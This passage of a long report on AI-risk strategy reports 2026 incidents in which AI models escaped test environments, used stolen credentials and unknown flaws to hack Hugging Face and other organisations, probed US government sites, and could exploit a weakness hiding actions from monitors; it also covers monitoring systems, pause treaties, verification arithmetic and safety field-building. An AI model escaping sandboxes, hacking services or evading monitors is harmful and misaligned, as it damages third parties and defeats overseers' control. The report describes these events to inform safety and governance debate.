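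The history of the policy supports the claim that rivals copy a careful company, so g is probably above zero, but it is also evidence against the claim that such a company will stay careful when care puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic can reply that a pause by one company would only let less careful ones take the lead, and that withdrawing a promise is more honest than defining it so loosely that it is easy to keep. But every company in the race can make the first argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

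### The break-ins of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion when OpenAI traced it to its own AI.

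OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had previously monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. If these find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

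Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing its records of 141,000 test runs. It also paused some training that summer. Companies with less of a reputation for caution had similar accidents. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. In September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had made enquiries.

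These incidents are evidence against the claim that careful builders build more safely. Anthropic's models broke into as many organisations as Google's did, though the rates may differ, since nobody has published how many tests each company ran. Anthropic compares better on disclosure, because it reported its break-ins after its own review. Both sides of the debate can also cite OpenAI's new monitoring system. Few outsiders could have built such a system and tried it on the strongest models, but OpenAI's own models had made it urgent.

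OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they found developers' keys to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

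Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but that the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations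 about unauthorised activity by its agents. It released a new flagship model in November.

Anthropic made its largest concession on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its capabilities teams to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had already found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, and that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

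Anthropic has therefore slowed down even though it withdrew its binding promise to pause nine months earlier. But the delay is small beside the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic develops AI at twice its former pace, and all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, it would still average 2 × 46/52 = 1.77 times its former pace, and its other research is in fact continuing. The delay also had no obvious financial cost. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't regard the news as a disaster.

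OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and Anthropic's delay has lasted six weeks so far. Both are shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. These delays show that both companies will give up some speed, but they are much weaker evidence of what either would do if stopping meant falling behind for good.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be done or how he would find out if it can't. The objection is serious because Anthropic couldn't tell from the biology tests whether its models had crossed a threshold it had chosen itself. Outside evaluators working at the companies might notice problems that the staff miss or prefer not to see. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators the same access as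 employees, but thezvi reports that they get less in practice because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Whether to take a job there

A person can think that a company does harm and still do good by working there. Suppose that a company of 5,000 people adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, or 10,000 microdooms, an average of 2 per employee. A safety researcher there who averts 20 microdooms, and adds 5 by making the company's products better, still lowers the risk by 15. She should subtract from this what the runner-up for her job would have achieved and what she could have done elsewhere.

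Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, reasoned in much this way when he left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic write its description of how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and that he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he doesn't consider whether the company does more good than harm decisive, because he knows people who seem to him right to do safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful.

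He also answers people who want to restrain AI development and think this is best done from outside the companies, because the companies have strong reasons to resist it. He agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that extra time is useful mainly if somebody learns to make AI safe during it, and that some steps towards restraint, such as sharing evidence of danger, are easiest for people in the companies. Yudkowsky likewise advised people in 2021 to join whoever was ahead.

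A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that Carlsmith's job matters. The most dangerous AI would probably be one that disobeys its makers, and better instructions won't help if the AI ignores them. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but replies that an AI might also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as King Midas was ruined when his wish was granted. He also says he is unusually well suited to this work.

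The most persuasive argument against taking such a job is the risk to independence. Employees may come to share their colleagues' opinions, or keep quiet about the company's mistakes. Their presence may also persuade outsiders that the company is safer than it is. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that the field may be relying on it too heavily, and that by joining he makes this worse. He says publicly that he is substantially more worried about misalignment than he believes is typical there, so that nobody mistakes his move for a general endorsement.

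Owning shares in an AI company makes it harder to judge the company's safety independently. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who evaluates whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is dangerous. An employee with $4 million in shares would lose $1 million if that conclusion cut the share price by a quarter. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he admits that they might still distort his judgment. He could remove most of that risk by refusing the shares or giving them away.

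Outsiders can avoid these pressures, as Tsimerman did by founding an institute instead of joining OpenAI. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring from outside the company. But outsiders see only what a company lets them see, and can publish only what it doesn't redact. An employee may see more but be less free to talk about it. Carlsmith therefore agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there. He can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he says that if he found he couldn't, it would be a strong reason to leave.

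## Slowing or halting development by agreement

A company that pauses alone can stop for only a few weeks or months before it falls too far behind its rivals. An agreement would stop the rivals too. Some people want a permanent ban on AI beyond a certain level of ability. Others want a halt that would last, perhaps for decades, until there was good evidence that going further was safe. The most modest proposal is to let development continue until AI can almost take over AI research, and then to delay the last step for about a year.

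### From dismissal to open discussion

In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could arrange a useful delay, and few people who worried about AGI were trying to. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that she found it odd that people who expected AI to kill everyone hardly discussed building less of it. She noted that societies had held back other tempting technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, without a world government or a perfect treaty. She also thought people were too quick to assume an arms race with China, since no country would benefit from being the first to build an AI that kills everyone.

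In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

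ChatGPT and the public debate that followed changed MIRI's plans. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had previously put more hope in alignment research because an agreement faced obvious obstacles. But it had lost confidence that researchers would finish in time, and officials and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

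Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She expected to achieve more by giving regulators and companies technical evidence than by hoping for strong regulation within one to three years. That period is nearly over, and no government has ordered a halt. Someone replying to Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage technical research. By the count Hazem uses, the number of technical safety researchers has grown by about a fifth a year, so any discouragement was mild.

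Two documents from late 2025 made the demands more specific. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. In November, a group at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

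Heads of AI companies took up a milder version in 2026. Amodei's September essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a website from July, and uses the same central phrase. He argues that today's models are finally worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits first, with governments helping to resolve legal obstacles, since agreements between competitors to limit output can violate competition law. Democratic governments would then approach authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

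In November Amodei proposed a law, though he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI, the law would let regulators block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an expert agency could extend the wait.

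The waiting period would limit the speed of the feedback loop. If each generation of models takes six months, an extra three months slows the pace by a third. If AI becomes so good at research that a generation takes two weeks, the same wait cuts the pace from 26 generations a year to between three and five. A company could still get round the wait by making many small improvements, none of which alone counted as a much more capable model.

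Critics found the plan too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think regulators can't judge models one by one because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Dangerous companies might then continue with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of what the essay recommends.

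thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would separate two objections that Amodei runs together. If he fears only that China would continue, a verified agreement would satisfy him. If he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone, no agreement would.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much more in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and that the United States would seek agreements to prevent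 its development anywhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. Republicans lost ground in the November elections, but the bill would still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

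### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's first essay almost at once. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb the country's AI and preserve American dominance. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He had also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an official American document that mentions superintelligence may mean any kind of AI.

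Three days after the speech, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

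Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump, speaking at the regional summit there, advised caution about AI but said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. The two presidents did agree that no major military operation should begin without a human decision, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

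As of early December, neither government has accepted any limit on training, chips or the abilities of models. The military rule concerns how armed forces use AI, and would allow either country to build a superintelligence as long as a person gave the orders. The warning channel could still matter, because a government warned by its rival about a runaway system is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

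Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restrictions may give American companies a longer lead, which would make it safer for them to slow down. They also make it easier for Beijing to see any American proposal for restraint as a way to stay ahead.

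### What an agreement would limit

The parties need a limit that outsiders can check. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, because capability is what makes a model dangerous, but he hasn't said where to set them. Such thresholds also depend on tests, and Anthropic's own tests of biological knowledge often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. A regulator might not learn that a system met this definition until somebody had built it.

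MIRI's draft treaty mainly limits computation instead, which inspectors can estimate before training starts. It would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them. People could keep using existing models. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building.

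Some arithmetic shows why the limit on chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days.

| Chips in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
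| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need five years to reach the forbidden level, while someone with 1,000 would need a month. These figures assume that training methods don't improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves what once took 27 times as many. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, although such research is much harder to police than a building full of chips.

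Inspectors could count new chips fairly easily, because nearly all the most advanced ones come from a few factories. Bessent says that China is developing its own chips and has bought few of the American ones it is allowed to buy, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Governments would have to compare owners' declarations with sales records, and check electricity use and satellite images for undeclared data centres.

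Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model in training, and that developers keep a record of how they produced it. Inspectors would pick stretches of the record at random, run them again and check that they got the same result. Suppose that a developer falsifies 5 per cent of the stretches. The chance of finding at least one false stretch in 60 is

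1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95.

If the developer falsifies only 1 per cent, inspectors need about 300 stretches to have the same chance. The method works without trust in the developer, but inspectors must see some of its secrets, and companies have already been reluctant to show these even to evaluators they invited.

A breach could be an undeclared group of chips, a training run above the limit, forbidden research, or a refusal to admit inspectors. The draft treaty provides for short-notice inspections, then increasingly severe responses, with force as the last resort. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if it violated a moratorium. This threat may deter cheating, but it could also start a war over a mistaken report, so even a suspicious government has a reason to want good inspections.

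The other parties must also respond quickly to a violation. A government that expelled the inspectors and seized a million of its own declared chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. If the other parties took two weeks to agree on what had happened and two more to act, they would stop the run only a day before it finished. An agreement is therefore safer if the parties spread chips over several countries, or fit them with locks that stop them working unless inspectors regularly renew a permit.

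### What a year's delay has to achieve

Delay costs lives if AGI would have saved them. About 60 million people die each year in a world of 8.2 billion. If AGI would have prevented all these deaths at once, a delay of one year has to lower the probability of extinction by

60 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0073,

or about 0.7 percentage points, to save as many present lives as it costs.

This slightly overstates the requirement, because AGI can't save anyone if it kills everyone. Let P be the probability that it does so without a delay, N the population, and D the number who die during the delay. A delay saves lives on balance if it reduces P by more than

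(1 − P) × D / (N − D).

The next table applies this to forecasts from earlier in the report, treating each as the chance that AGI kills everyone. This overstates that chance for some forecasts. Samotsvety's figure, for example, also covers other catastrophes.

| Source of P | P | Reduction needed for one year (points) | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.73 | More than all of it |
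| Experts in the same tournament | 3% | 0.71 | 24% |
| Survey of AI researchers (median) | 5% | 0.70 | 14% |
| Samotsvety | 25% | 0.55 | 2.2% |
| A thorough pessimist | 90% | 0.07 | 0.08% |

On these assumptions, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should oppose even a year's delay, although the superforecasters themselves might not accept that AGI would end all deaths. On Samotsvety's estimate, a year's delay is justified if it removes a forty-fifth of the risk. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the delay would be justified for anyone who puts P at a few per cent or more.

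If AGI would prevent only half of all deaths, the requirement halves to about 0.37 points. How quickly the cures spread makes little difference. Even if they took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would push back each stage of the rollout by a year and still result in about 60 million more deaths in total.

The age of the people who die during the delay may matter more. Suppose that AGI would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive. A year's delay then loses 600 million life-years out of 328 billion, and has to cut the risk by only 0.18 percentage points. If AGI would instead end ageing, old and young would gain about equally, and the required cut goes back up to 0.7 points. Counting future generations, with Hazem's 90 billion people at stake, lowers it to 0.07 points.

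A badly enforced delay also raises the risk that AGI kills everyone. If there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody cheats and builds AGI first, and that AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to kill everyone, the delay adds 2 percentage points of risk. The expected deaths from this added risk are almost three times the deaths from ordinary causes that the delay would allow, so the quality of the inspections can matter more than how quickly AGI would have cured disease.

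The economist Charles Jones considered how much danger is worth accepting for economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it whenever they like, and consumption then stays where it is. They should stop once a year of life is worth more than

10% / 1% = 10

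years' consumption. A year of life is now worth about six. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, they reach ten only when consumption is 55 times higher, after 40 years of AI and a 33 per cent cumulative chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, in a way economists often assume, people should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4 per cent. With an annual risk of 2 per cent, they should never start in either case.

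Jones reaches a very different conclusion when AI also makes people live longer. If it halves the death rate, even the more cautious people should accept a one-time extinction risk of roughly 25 to 30 per cent. Extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so the case against delay depends mostly on medicine.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was one of the first to write about the dangers of superintelligence, takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people now alive and compares the technology to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and would live 1,400 years on average if everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy young adult. The gamble then increases life expectancy whenever the risk of catastrophe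 is below

1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97%.

On these terms, a permanent ban would almost never be right. But this calculation compares only building superintelligence now with never building it, and waiting can be better than either. In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

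The best length of a delay depends on how fast the risk falls during it. If P starts at 20 per cent and each year of waiting removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, people should keep waiting as long as the reduction in risk from another year outweighs what is lost by waiting.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 1.3% |
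| 20% | 8 years | 3.4% |
| 5% | 9 years | 12.6% |
| 2% | None | 20% |

Faster safety research can therefore make a delay more worthwhile and also reduce its ideal length. A delay of decades is harder to justify if we count only the lives of people alive today. About 1.7 billion people would die during a halt of 29 years, which is long enough for the enhanced researchers in the earlier example to grow up and do their work. To be justified on that basis, the halt would have to lower the risk by 20 percentage points if the risk started at 25 per cent, but by fewer than 3 if it started at 90 per cent.

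If Amodei is right that researchers learn most from the strongest models, a short delay near the end of development has the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. But someone has to recognise when to begin it, and if capabilities are rising very quickly, misjudging by a few months could mean starting too late.

### Preparing for an opening

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" even if they aren't ready to halt development. The switch would consist of the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if officials later decide to. Governments would need to know where the chips are, who may order a shutdown, and how to stop copies of a model already running elsewhere.

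Such preparations are worth the probability of a political opening multiplied by the difference that readiness would make. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the US and Chinese governments will seriously want an agreement in the next few years. Without tested tools they have a 15 per cent chance of making one that works, and with them a 40 per cent chance. If a working agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the preparations are worth

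0.10 × (0.40 − 0.15) × 5 = 0.125 points,

or 1,250 microdooms. This would justify the work of many people, although the opening will probably never come. Readiness also makes it more valuable to persuade politicians. Raising the probability of an opening by one point is worth 75 microdooms without the tools and 200 with them.

Opportunities for agreement can come suddenly and pass. MIRI hoped in early 2024 that groundwork would be useful after a major AI disaster that left most people alive. On a smaller scale, the break-ins of 2026 led within a few months to new bills, a new dialogue and demands for restraint from company heads. An older example is the 1963 nuclear test ban between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It left out underground explosions, partly because the three countries couldn't agree on how many inspections would be enough to detect them, and underground tests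 continued for decades. Better seismic detection might have made a wider ban easier to accept, but it couldn't have solved the political problem of mistrust of inspectors.

Some of the work has to start before there is an opening for an agreement. Engineers have to design, attack and redesign a device that monitors chips before rival governments will both trust it, and if it has to be built into the chip, older chips without it will stay in use for years. Agreeing in advance on red lines, the levels of ability that should trigger a halt, would also save time when a model reached one. A government that waits until then has to settle the definition while its own companies insist that the model is safe. However, the parties could use the hope of a later halt as an excuse to carry on in the meantime, especially if they keep moving the red lines.

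### Rivals who do not sign

A government may welcome an agreement that everybody kept and still fear, as Amodei does, that a rival will build AGI first. For example, two governments might each give a score of 1 to building a safe AGI themselves, 0.3 to the other government building one, and 0 to catastrophe. In this example, each is equally likely to win a race, and after a joint halt both continue with equal care and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe.

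| What happens | Score if a lone builder faces a 10% risk and a race a 20% risk | Score if the risks are 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The rival halts and this government continues | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both continue | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| This government halts and the rival continues | 0.27 | 0.15 |

With the lower risks, each government prefers a joint halt to a race but would do even better by cheating, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. With the higher risks, neither government gains by cheating. Each will halt if it is confident that the other will too, and inspections are useful mainly for providing that confidence. The change comes when a lone builder's risk passes 38 per cent. This supports Grace's point that the danger can remove the incentive to race, but only if both governments believe in the danger. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he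 thinks the first column describes his situation.

A government that halts while its rival continues does badly. A treaty can address this by taking effect only when both have signed. Until then, the leading country can slow down and stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough for substantial precautions, and Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If Chinese developers mostly learn by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Smaller countries could refuse to sign, but they would have trouble buying enough chips if the United States, China and the chipmaking countries all enforced the treaty.

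### Stored-up chips, state power and the fear of losing

Chips can accumulate during a halt and make later progress sudden. Suppose each year the world's stock of chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. After a three-year halt, developers could immediately train a model with 8 × 27 = 216 times the effective computation of the last one. Such a jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers would have no chance to study intermediate models.

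An agreement can reduce the jump by limiting chip production and gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. If the limit doubled every six months, developers would take a year and a half to absorb the eightfold stock of chips, but this would add to the drawbacks of the delay. Better methods are harder to limit than chips or training runs. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would leave a sixfold jump, which is another reason to keep delays short or save them for when they matter most.

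A body that can inspect every data centre and shut down any AI project has a great deal of power. If governments exempt their own armed forces and intelligence agencies, a halt could leave AGI entirely under government control. Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet-level department, which would answer to the president, even one who wanted the most powerful AI for himself. A treaty that lowered the risk of AI takeover by 5 percentage points but raised the risk of an equally bad permanent dictatorship by 6 would make matters worse.

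Supporters of a treaty can reply that the power needed to enforce it is narrower than it sounds. Inspectors would monitor large collections of specialised chips, which few people own, and leave ordinary computers alone. A treaty can also bind governments and let rival states inspect one another, which would make it harder for a government to build AGI in secret. Without a treaty, power may also become concentrated if one company or country builds AGI before anyone can restrain it. These replies are strongest for a short-term agreement between several states. A global authority that had to police research for decades would need much more intrusive powers.

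The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky's warning that public fear would turn into racing. Trump answered the loudest warnings so far by promising to encourage the technology, and his treasury secretary says a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Yet his administration set up the dialogue with China within two weeks of Amodei's essay, and both governments now say publicly that people must keep AI under control. Officials were treating AI as a strategic prize long before the warnings became loud, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings have added to the racing.

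## Training researchers and informing the public

Safety research needs researchers, and a treaty needs support from officials and voters. Some people therefore recruit, teach or persuade others, on the theory that this multiplies their own effort. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, compares doing safety work yourself with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of her life. Someone who persuades such a friend early on and then returns to research has nearly doubled the good their career does. A broadcaster might change thousands of people's votes, though each vote matters much less than a career.

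A trainer can take credit only for people who would not have come anyway. Each of them also adds less as the field grows.

### The size of the field

The September 2025 count of 1,100 full-time workers covers organisations that work openly on AI safety. It lists about 620 people at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations that do policy, advocacy and similar work. It leaves out academics and company researchers who do relevant work but don't call it AI safety. Some entries are clearly wrong. One institute had about 18 technical staff, but the count listed only 10, and someone at another thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

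If the number of technical staff kept growing by 21 per cent a year, it would reach nearly 800 by December 2026. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees to projects such as alignment would add to that. The total is therefore probably above 1,100 by now, and Todd's estimate of thousands may be right if the field is defined more broadly.

Spending is harder to add up, because AI companies pay for much of the research and seldom publish their safety budgets. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work related to AI. That is about $136,000 for every person in the count. Efforts to get safety measures adopted receive less than a tenth as much funding as research, according to the summary of a report by Michael Dickens for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The report also cites an estimate from LinkedIn profiles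 that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

### What a training programme buys

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, commissioned two models to compare training programmes. The models express benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

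Other work counts for more or less. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of the scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time is worth a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, has ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness. Much other research has none. For each participant, the models calculate

QARYs equal researcher type × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time worked × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI).

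They do this with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. In the simplest example, $100,000 pays for a programme that gives each of 100 researchers a 1 per cent chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. Over 60 years this adds 0.6 QARYs per person, or 60 in total, so $1 million would buy 600. But the full models treat research done next year as 20 per cent less valuable than research done now. At that rate, 60 years of work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work done today, and $1 million would buy 45 QARYs instead of 600.

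The table combines results from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The two rows marked as direct funding are the baseline for comparing the programs.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day course for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
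| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Direct funding: a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Direct funding: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a leading conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
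| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The undergraduate stipends and all three programmes for professionals did better than paying a scientist. The university group did better only than paying a doctoral student.

The scientist's score of 84 for one year comes from the weights. CAIS assumes that the funder finds someone ten times as able as the average researcher and moves her from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 before small reductions for discounting and productivity. Training programmes have a much smaller effect on each participant, but they reach far more people for the money. The social event cost about $15 a head, and CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. Many of them were professors, whose time CAIS weights tenfold.

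On these figures each guest contributed about 0.4 QARYs, because the event slightly changed what guests worked on afterwards. CAIS estimated such changes by asking practitioners, and admits that this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the event would still beat the scientist. But a few minutes at a party may not have changed anyone's research, in which case the event achieved nothing. A funder also couldn't get the same return by spending $1 million on such events, because there are only so many large conferences and professors.

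The relevance weights matter even more. CAIS says that a programme's value could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views of them. When it imagined a cheaper version of the prize, on making AI averse to seeking power, a topic it considers ten times as relevant as trojans, the estimate rose from 390 QARYs per $1 million to 9,900. A funder who disagrees with CAIS about which research is useful should therefore ignore the published ranking and run the models with different weights.

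The discount mostly lowers the estimated value of programmes for students. If an undergraduate becomes a researcher in eight years, their work then is worth only 0.8⁸ = 0.17 times as much as the same work today. Before adjustments for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, the undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the trojan prize 5,500. Afterwards the prize was slightly ahead. CAIS chose 20 per cent because early researchers can shape a young field. Someone who thinks the best safety research has to wait for more advanced models would choose a lower rate, or even a negative one, and favour programmes for students.

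### What evaluations have found

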